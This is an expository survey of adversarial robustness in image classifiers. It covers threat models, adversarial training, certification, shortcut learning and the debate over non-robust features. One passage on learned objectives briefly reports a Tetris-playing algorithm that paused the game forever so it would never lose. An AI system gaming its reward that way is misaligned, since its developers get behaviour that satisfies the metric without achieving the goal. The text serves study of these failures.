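# Does robustness to one threat model show that a model learned the intended features?

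## Threat models, kinds of robustness and intended features

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained model's outputs stay correct when its inputs change. It drew wide attention in the 2010s, after researchers found that very small, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make an accurate neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the best-known case, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda. The change was too small for a person to see, but a neural network, which had recognised the panda in the original, labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

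Researchers have since found ways to train networks that withstand many such changes. This robustness might show that a network has learned to recognise pandas in the way its designers intended, and that it will therefore also cope with fog, an unfamiliar camera or a panda in an odd place. Whether it shows this depends on the definitions of "robust" and "intended", and the literature uses several for each.

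### Classifiers and features

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes it geometrically. Every possible image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The borders between regions form the decision boundary. An adversarial example, such as the altered panda, is a point that lies very close to a correctly labelled image but on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

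To train a classifier, developers collect labelled examples and adjust the network's weights, its internal numbers, to lower the average loss, a measure of error. They then check its accuracy on a test set of examples not used in training, usually a random portion of the same collection. Studies in this literature often use ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten.

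*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function from inputs to real numbers, such as one that scores how furry an image is. In the paper's two-class setting, where the label y is +1 or −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning that it correlates with the label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that no person would notice.

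### Threat models and norms

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what changes to the input are allowed, since an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a panda with one of a gibbon. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities in the threat model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, assumes that the attacker knows the whole network. It defines the threat model by the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may add to an input x.

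Under one of the threat models in that ranking, an attacker given an ImageNet photograph of a panda may raise or lower each colour value of every pixel by up to 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacker may make no other change, such as rotating the picture, sticking a label on the panda or photographing it again in snow.

The limit of 4/255 is a budget, written ε, on the size of a perturbation, and a norm is a way of measuring that size. A perturbation of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image is a list of about 150,000 separate changes. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change. The l1 norm is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of an l2 size of 1.0 when pixel values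 are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. It could mean one pixel changed by 255 of the original steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An l1 budget of 1.0 would allow 100 pixels only about 2.5 steps each.

The sets of changes allowed under different norms overlap only in part. A change of 100 steps to a single colour value fits within an l2 budget of 0.5 but far exceeds an l-infinity budget of 4/255. A change of 4 steps to every value fits the l-infinity budget exactly, but its l2 size is about 6, far above the l2 budget of 0.5.

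An attack from one threat model therefore cannot refute a claim about another. According to Carlini and colleagues, if a defence is claimed to resist l2 perturbations up to 1.5, an l-infinity attack shows something about its practical value but does not break it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, also warns against comparing attack success rates directly across threat models.

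### Worst-case robustness and how to measure it

Adversarial robustness is performance under the worst change that the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition its usual form. For a classifier f, a loss L and inputs x with true labels y, the quantity to keep small is

E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

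For one image, the inner part finds the perturbation within the budget that does the most damage. The outer part averages that damage over images. Papers usually report a simpler figure called robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation.

No one can compute this share exactly for large networks, so researchers find upper and lower bounds for it. An attack gives an upper bound, because failing to find a harmful perturbation does not prove that none exists. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back into the ball whenever it leaves. Weak attacks make a model look more robust than it is, and later researchers have broken many published defences with stronger ones. Croce and colleagues therefore run four attacks, one after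 another, on each entry.

Adversarial training uses the same formula as a training objective. At each step, the developer attacks the current network on a batch of training images, then updates the weights using the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a strong iterative attack. By 2021, the top entry in the RobustBench ranking had 66.56% accuracy under attacks with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and 92.23% on unaltered images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that adversarial training takes up to fifty times as much computation as standard training.

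A certificate is a proof that a classifier's output stays the same for every input in a stated set around a given input. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Exact certification methods determine whether a harmful perturbation exists. Conservative methods either prove that none exists or abstain, sometimes even when the classifier is safe.

Cohen and colleagues certify a classifier that works by vote. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy with a base network, and returns the most frequent label. The larger the winning label's lead, the larger the l2 ball within which the vote provably cannot change. On ImageNet, the classifier was correct with a certified radius of 0.5 on 49% of test images, and correct on 67% when no certificate was required. The certificate proves that the output stays the same throughout the ball, but not that the true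 label does. If the true label changes within the ball, the classifier makes an invariance error by keeping its output the same.

### Corruptions and new data

Most damage to images is not caused by an adversary. Corruption robustness is average accuracy under noise, blur, fog, compression and similar damage, whereas adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case. The two can differ greatly. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random conditions. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, while an adversary might find it directly.

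*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity each. For each type, the benchmark adds up a network's error rates over the five levels and divides by the total for AlexNet, an older network used as a baseline. The mean corruption error is the average of these ratios over the 15 types, as a percentage. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scores 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet by definition. Part of ResNet-50's improvement comes from making fewer mistakes on clean pictures, so the paper also reports a relative version that subtracts each network's clean error before dividing.

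Distributional robustness is robustness to test data that were collected differently from the training data, or in which correlations from the training data no longer hold. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a collection of ten such tests, distinguishes two situations. In one, the test data come from sources absent in training, such as a new hospital or wildlife camera, and the usual score is average accuracy on data from those sources. In the other, the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions, and the usual score is accuracy on the group on which the model does worst.

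The two ways of scoring can give very different results for the same model. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, putting most waterbirds on water. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 showed a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background.

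Comparing models' robustness is also difficult because the model that is more accurate on shifted data may have lost far more accuracy. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give the example of two imaginary classifiers, one that falls from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. They therefore fit a trend through models without special robustness training to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which its shifted accuracy exceeds that prediction.

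### Shortcuts and intended features

All these scores describe behaviour on some set of inputs. They do not directly show which properties of an image produced the answer, and quite different rules may earn the same score. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the labels, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

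At least three rules would have passed the ordinary test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues arrange such rules in nested sets. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also succeed on fresh data of the same kind, and only some of those still work when the data change systematically. A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on fresh data of the same kind but fails after the change. The intended solution still works after the change because it uses intended features, the properties the designers want the decision to depend on.

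The same pattern occurs outside toy examples. Networks have recognised cows by the grass beneath them. One network appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but had partly learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the picture. Identifying the hospital helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. The grass and the token are spurious features, meaning that they correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it.

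Which features count as spurious depends on someone's purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition, the standard one in statistics. Much more common reasons for calling a correlation spurious were that it fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), could do harm (28%) or is not what a person would use (18%); some papers gave more than one reason. The same feature can be spurious by one of these criteria and not by another. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list texture and background among the nonessential features of an image. Geirhos and colleagues consider texture an important attribute of an object, and see a problem only when a network defines the object by texture alone.

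Much confusion comes from treating three properties of a feature as one: that it predicts the label, that humans recognise it, and that the designers intended the model to use it. Grass predicts "cow" and is easy to see, but no designer intended the model to use it. Designers may also want a model to use features that people cannot see. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance, and Buckner asks whether progress on problems such as protein folding might depend on patterns that people cannot perceive. He cautions that some of those patterns may be artefacts of the method, which, like a lens flare, can be useful for prediction without being part of the thing under study.

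The term "non-robust feature" can cause the same confusion. Buckner glosses it as a feature that humans cannot comprehend. Ilyas and colleagues formally define a useful feature as non-robust if some perturbation within the threat model can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label, whether or not humans can comprehend the feature. An attacker who may shift each colour value by 4 steps in 255 can shift the average greenness of the lower half of a photograph by at most 4 steps, which is too little to make a meadow's average match a desert's. Greenness is therefore a robust feature under this threat model, but it is still a spurious feature for a cow detector.

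### From robustness to the intended objective

The hope that robustness reveals what a model has learned can now take a more exact form, as an inference in three steps:

1. A model that is robust under one threat model is also robust under others.
2. A model with such broad robustness relies on the intended features.
3. A system that relies on the intended features pursues the intended objective.

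Each step may be provable, may hold as a statistical tendency among trained models, or may not hold at all, and this can differ between pairs of threat models.

Some transfers of robustness between threat models can be proved. The largest single change in a perturbation never exceeds the perturbation's l2 norm, so a classifier that withstands every l-infinity perturbation up to 8/255 must also withstand every l2 perturbation up to 8/255, or about 0.03. But the usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about sixteen times larger, and the argument doesn't guarantee robustness at that size. Cohen and colleagues proved a more useful link between accuracy under random noise and worst-case l2 robustness, though their guarantee applies to a classifier that takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not to the network itself. Beyond such cases the evidence is empirical, and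 results in one setting can mislead about another. Koh and colleagues cite a method that improves robustness on a standard image collection but consistently harms it on satellite images.

There is an argument for inferring intended features from robustness. Ilyas and colleagues point out that adversarial training penalises reliance on any feature that the attacker can reverse, and so removes one large class of unintended features. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that the internal representations of robust networks seem closer to human intuition. Yet an unintended feature, such as the greenness of a meadow, can be both robust to small perturbations and familiar to people. A general proof that robustness implies intended features is also hard to imagine, because it would need a formal definition of the intended solution, and Geirhos and colleagues observe that such definitions are mostly out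 of reach for complex problems.

The step to objectives matters mainly for agents, which are systems that choose actions over time. An agent's learned objective is the goal that its behaviour pursues, which may differ from the goal its developers trained it for. Geirhos and colleagues relate one such failure to shortcut learning. An algorithm meant to play Tetris paused the game so that it would never lose. The fault was in the reward, which pausing satisfied. But an agent can also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently even if it perceives its surroundings correctly and receives a sound reward throughout training. To detect this, an experimenter has to create a situation in which the intended rule and its rival lead to different behaviour, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the stars and moons.

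## Robust and non-robust features: the 2019 experiments and their retests

In the pictures of stars and moons, anyone could see that position and shape were separate clues. Ilyas and colleagues also used conflicting clues, but some of theirs were patterns too faint for people to see. Their experiments are the best evidence that adversarial training moves a network towards the features its designers intended.

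### Measuring usefulness under attack

To measure how much of a feature's usefulness, the average of y·f(x), is left under attack, Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker choose the worst allowed perturbation for each input before taking the average. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E over (x, y) of [ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful feature is non-robust if this average falls below zero. Rescaling all features to have mean 0 and variance 1 makes the numbers comparable.

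*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the robust usefulness of a linear feature, a fixed weighted sum of pixel values, equals its ordinary usefulness minus ε times its sensitivity. Here ε is the attacker's perturbation budget, and sensitivity is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the feature's value. If ε is 0.5, a feature with a usefulness of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.2 has a robust usefulness of 0.3. A feature with the same usefulness but a sensitivity of 2 has a robust usefulness of −0.6, so the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

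### Two filtered training sets

Nobody can list a photograph's features and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select which features to keep. They began with a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with an l2 budget of 0.5, and treated the activations of its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training image, say of a ship, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the ship. They labelled the result "ship". The features used by the robust network were therefore still linked to the label, while everything else came from a random image and should have had no link with the label.

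This gave a "robust dataset". As a control, they made a "non-robust dataset" in the same way, but with a standard network as the filter. Its images look mostly like the random starting images, so an image labeled "ship" may look like a horse. They then trained new networks on each set with standard training and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Training set and method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy at l2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy at l2 budget 0.5 |
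| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset reached 48% accuracy under attack at the smaller budget without adversarial training. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method. The control network was trained on pictures that look mislabelled, yet it classified real photographs almost as well as usual. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the pictures did not just encode the filter's weights.

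### Relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues then built training sets in which the visible features indicated one class and the invisible features another. They altered each training image, by at most 0.5 in l2 norm, until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it with that class. In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other they always chose the next class on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". To a person, the images look unchanged, so the new labels look wrong.

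A new network trained on the randomly relabelled images reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, and one trained on the images with shifted labels reached 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The shifted version is the harder test, because its visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. A network that had learned from the shapes in those pictures would call a real bird a cat. The network gave the shifted answer on only 16.2% of test images. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the procedure, attacking a robust network instead. Small perturbations rarely change a robust network's answer, so they should have added little evidence for the new label. A network trained on the resulting images gave the correct answer on 5.8% of test images and the shifted answer on 65.5%.

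Non-robust features could also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If both networks learned the same faint patterns from the data, changing those patterns will mislead both. Of five architectures, those that learned most from the shifted set were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

### From robust features to intended ones

These results support the argument that robustness leads to intended features. Adversarial training removes the features that an attacker can reverse. Standard networks rely on such features and people cannot see them, so the features that remain might seem to be the ones people use. Ilyas and colleagues make a weaker claim, that adversarial training imposes a prior, which is a preference for some features over others. They worked out in a simple case which features it favors.

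In that case, the two classes form Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, with the same covariance Σ, which describes the spread in each direction. Suppose that in direction A the centres lie at 1 and −1 and the variance is 1, while in direction B they lie at 0.1 and −0.1 and the variance is 0.01. The two directions separate the classes equally well, because in both the centres are one standard deviation from zero. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by μ divided by the variance, so it gives B ten times the weight of A. But an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.2 can move a point from one centre to the other along B, and only a tenth of the way along A.

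For small budgets, and with a slight relaxation of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training finds the correct centres but an inflated covariance:

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4).

I is the identity matrix, which adds the same variance in every direction, and λ shrinks as the budget grows. With λ = 4, the variance assigned to A rises from 1 to about 1.46, and the variance assigned to B rises from 0.01 to about 0.31. The weight on B falls from ten times the weight on A to about half of it.

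The formula has no term for human perception or intent. Adversarial training makes the network rely less on direction B because differences along it are small in the attacker's norm. This would happen even if B were a hairline fracture that the designers wanted the network to find, and the network would still use A if A were an irrelevant cue, such as the greenness of a meadow. The formula also implies that the gradients of robust classifiers can align better with the direction between the classes, which may be why people find those gradients more meaningful. Adversarial training may also make a network so insensitive to changes in the input that it misses ones that alter the true label.

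There is more direct evidence that robust networks learn generally useful features. Salman and colleagues, in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), found that such networks often do better than standard ones when developers reuse them for new classification tasks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet itself. Reiichiro Nakano found a similar advantage in style transfer, repainting a photograph in the manner of another picture. Standard ResNets fail at it, but adversarially trained ones succeed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), then measured how far small perturbations could move the output of each layer. Two older networks that are good at style transfer had early layers almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, and style transfer worked with those layers but not with their fragile later ones.

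These findings support the idea that robust representations capture more of what is visible in a picture, but they are weaker evidence that the models learned the intended features. Recording grass and sky as well as animals may help a representation transfer better, so success on a new task does not show that the original classifier ignored the background.

### Leaks and bugs

The 2019 paper drew a set of published replies, several with new experiments. One concern was that the relabelled images contained some visible evidence for their new labels. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves it slightly towards the new label in every picture, and a network could learn from that change. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training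 a linear classifier on ten provably robust features alone. After training on the randomly relabelled set, it reached 23.5% on real test images, so part of the success on that set comes from robust features. After training on the shifted set, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the robust features there point firmly to the wrong class and a change of 0.1 is too small to overcome that.

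The definition of a non-robust feature is harder to defend than the experiment. Goh showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, although all of its useful content is robust. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition vacuous because every distribution has non-robust features under it. However, such mixtures cannot explain the result on the shifted set, because an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the robust part would then teach the network the wrong label. The main evidence for useful non-robust features is therefore the 43.7% test accuracy of the network trained on that set.

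Nakkiran also showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. The method searches for a perturbation that changes one network's prediction while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still classify the image correctly. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, these examples fooled their target network 98.6% of the time. They caused a freshly trained network to predict the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for examples from a standard attack. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of example. A network trained on the standard kind classified 23.7% of real test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on the new kind.

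Another example from Nakkiran shows that a network can be fragile without relying on unintended features. The task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones when a tenth of the training labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier withstands any l-infinity perturbation up to 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 had trained long enough to fit even the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The only feature to learn was brightness, which was the intended one.

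Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had claimed only that many adversarial examples, though not all, come from useful features, and that fixing the bugs in a network will therefore not make it robust. They responded similarly to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019), which trained a network on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels and found that it still did well on correctly labelled ones. Wrong labels can carry real information if they come from another network's mistakes. A network that associates frogs with green may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network trained on that label will learn the same association.

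### Learning without labels

The results so far come from networks that learn from labelled images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are also useful in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. They tried three methods: contrastive learning, where the network learns to give similar representations to altered copies of one image; masked image modelling, where it learns to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, where it learns to remove added noise.

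Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 following the 2019 recipe, and trained networks on them with each method and with ordinary supervised learning. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached after training on natural images. With the worst of the four methods, this ratio was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust dataset.

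Non-robust features also carried over poorly in the other direction. Those taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with supervised learning. Attacks did not carry over well either. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the classification objective reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, not real features.

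That conclusion depends on what "real" means. Under the 2019 definition, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and a pattern can do so without helping a network fill in a missing patch. Contrastive learning also teaches a network to ignore whatever changes between altered copies of an image, such as exact colours, so it may discard patterns that predict the label. The experiments therefore don't refute the correlation, but they undermine the idea that any capable learner would find these patterns. They also strengthen the case that visible features describe the contents of the picture better than these patterns do.

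Li and colleagues also questioned the robust dataset. Supervised learning on it gave 18.9% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5 under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks used in the RobustBench ranking, which is close to the original 21.85%. Accuracy fell to 12.4% at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, partly because that budget allows larger perturbations, with an l2 size of up to 0.87 on a CIFAR-10 image. But for a robust dataset made with an l-infinity-robust network, accuracy was 3.5% with supervised learning and 0.23% with the worst of the four learning methods. Li and colleagues infer that robust features alone do not make a network robust.

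### What adversarial training changes

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They repeated the 2019 experiments and got similar results for the relabelled sets, with accuracies of 62.0% for random labels and 33.4% for shifted ones. They also found the same weakness in the robust dataset. At an l-infinity budget of 8/255, a network trained on that dataset classified 2.0% of images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

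To find out why, Crawford and colleagues tested whether each adversarial example changes a feature of the data or exploits a quirk of one network. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting weights and measured how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output. They then divided this change by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that, for the copies, the image has in effect changed class. A score near 0 means that the perturbation works only on the network it targets, and they call such an example an adversarial bug. The method assumes that copies of a network learn much the same features, which they say may not hold for every architecture.

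For the network trained on the robust dataset, fewer than a tenth of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.1. Most of the attacks changed features that the copies had also learned. When Crawford and colleagues used this network as a filter to make another dataset, the images looked like those of the non-robust dataset. The network had apparently learned fragile features, even though its training images came from a robust network. On this account, whether a feature is robust depends both on the images and on how a network computes its answer from them. Standard training on filtered images does not force a network to compute its answer robustly.

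The same score can be used to check whether adversarial training removes non-robust features. In standard networks, the average l-infinity perturbation needed to change a shared feature was 0.013, or about 3/255. In adversarially trained networks it was 0.051, or about 13/255, which made these features roughly four times harder to manipulate. With a large enough budget, however, the attacks succeeded again, mostly by changing shared features. A feature is non-robust only relative to a particular budget, so adversarial training cannot remove non-robust features at every budget.

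A network can also become more robust without changing the features it uses. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights, rather than its inputs, change slightly. At a budget of 1/255, it raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. Among the attacks that still succeeded, the share scoring below 0.1 fell from 64% to 28%, which suggests that the network had lost many of its bugs. But its features were as fragile as before, since the perturbation needed to change a shared feature remained at 0.013. A modest gain in robustness is therefore poor evidence that a network has begun to use different features.

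Other researchers have looked for the change inside the network, in superposition. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons and interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversarial examples exploit this interference, and find that adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training does this by making the network drop non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent.

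Elimadi trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In one experiment, 30 features had values up to 6, and the other 70, which stood in for non-robust features, had values up to only 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at every setting, including settings where standard training dropped none.

The experiment's design almost guarantees the perfect match. The paper's formula gives the attacker a budget of roughly 0.9 or more, over four times the largest value of a small feature. The error from dropping a feature also grows with the square of its size, so dropping a small feature adds only about 1/900 as much error as dropping a large one. The task has no labels either, so none of the features is predictive in the 2019 sense. The experiment supports the narrower claim that adversarial training discards signals that the attacker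 can overwhelm.

### Medical images and misleading patterns

The faint patterns in CIFAR-10's tiny images might be peculiar to that dataset. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial examples reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides (chance is 11%) and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays (chance is 50%). Because the new labels were random, some of this accuracy may come from the kind of leak that Goh found. Shifted labels would have made the test stricter.

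They also measured how much accuracy networks lose without such features. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.6% to 76.1%, and on the retinal scans from 82.9% to 72.6%. But when they added noise, blur and other damage to the test images, the adversarially trained networks scored 45.8% on the slides and 60.9% on the scans, while the standard networks scored 24.9% and 27.7%. The adversarially trained networks did better on four of the five damaged sets, all but pneumonia. All the damage was artificial, so the study doesn't show how either kind of network would do on images from another hospital.

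Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in *Natural Jammers*. Only the standard network was right on 10.0% of the images, an expected advantage of using every available pattern, while the robust network alone was right on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues propose that faint patterns, which they call natural jammers, mislead the standard network on these 4.3%.

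To test this, they removed fine detail from the 4.3% with a filter, and the standard network then classified 31.8% of them correctly. Cropping the outer 2% of every image removed about a third of the pictures from the group, but about as many others joined it. When they transplanted the fine detail of a misclassified picture onto a correctly classified one, the network gave the second picture the first one's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. A jammer therefore misleads the network in combination with the rest of a particular picture, rather than wherever it appears.

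This evidence calls for caution because Zhang and colleagues selected images that the standard network got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and any alteration could only raise it. Many small alterations will move images near the decision boundary across it, and the steady turnover after cropping also fits this simpler explanation. Even taking the evidence at face value, the filter corrected less than a third of the errors. Images that only the robust network got wrong were also more than twice as common as images that only the standard network got wrong.

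### Errors and facts about the data

Nakkiran's examples are errors, since each perturbation exploits a fault in one network and does not work on another trained on the same data. But the patterns in the relabelled sets are facts about images of this kind, even though people cannot see them. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately assembled set of test images, and the one trained on shifted labels scored 44%. The patterns therefore predict the labels of images that were not used to find them.

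The non-robust features could still be artefacts of how the pictures were taken or shrunk, like the lens flare in Buckner's comparison, rather than facts about birds and ships. Accuracy on more images from similar sources cannot rule this out. There is also no sharp line between visible and invisible patterns. Buckner describes an experiment in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which labels a computer would give them. They did better than chance on most of the images.

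Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people chose the notion of similarity that makes these features count as fragile. People also choose what a classifier is for. A clinic that will always use the same scanner may want its classifier to use a faint pattern that improves its diagnoses, while a developer who plans to sell the system to other hospitals may want the classifier to ignore it. Adversarial training keeps or removes the pattern based on its size in a norm, regardless of its source.

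## Adversarial attacks, random noise and image corruptions

One might expect a classifier that ignores small patterns to also cope with other small changes, such as the grain in a photograph taken in poor light. This is the first step of the inference, from robustness under one threat model to robustness under others. Part of this step can be proved for random noise, but the evidence for blur, fog and similar corruptions is experimental and mixed.

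### The distance to the nearest error

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) compares two ways of examining the same set of errors. An adversarial attack searches for the error nearest to an image, while a noise test measures how often random changes to the image cause an error.

Suppose a tester adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every colour value of an image, and the classifier gets a share m of the noisy copies wrong. If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. However many pixels the image has, that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s. The classifier errs when this number exceeds the distance d to the boundary, so

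d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

If s = 0.1, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, and the error rate is 1%, then the nearest error is at an l2 distance of about 0.23, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise is s times the square root of the number of colour values, or about 39 for a 224-by-224-pixel image, which has 150,528 values. Noise of that length causes an error only 1% of the time, but an attacker who knows the right direction can cause one with a change about 167 times shorter. Spread evenly over the image, that change would alter each value by about 0.15 of a step on the 0–255 scale.

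Ford and colleagues found that the formula describes real networks fairly well, even though their boundaries are curved. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network had a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than the formula predicts.

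The formula is only approximate for any one image. At s = 0.08, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as "miniature poodle", so the formula puts the poodle boundary at a distance of 0.246. A targeted attack found a poodle error at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong class found a misclassification as "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

### What holds for curved boundaries

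The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to error regions of any shape. It implies that, of all the regions that contain 1% of the noisy copies, one with a flat boundary leaves the typical noisy copy farthest from an error. So for any classifier with an error rate m below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −s · Φ⁻¹(m). With the numbers above, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network has learned. To raise the median distance to 0.5, a developer would have to reduce the error rate at this noise level to below about three in ten million.

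The theorem measures distances from noisy copies, not from the clean image. A high error rate in noise means that errors must be close to these copies, but a low rate doesn't mean they are far away, because errors can fill thin regions that random noise almost never hits. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by certifying the majority vote of the classifier's predictions on noisy copies instead.

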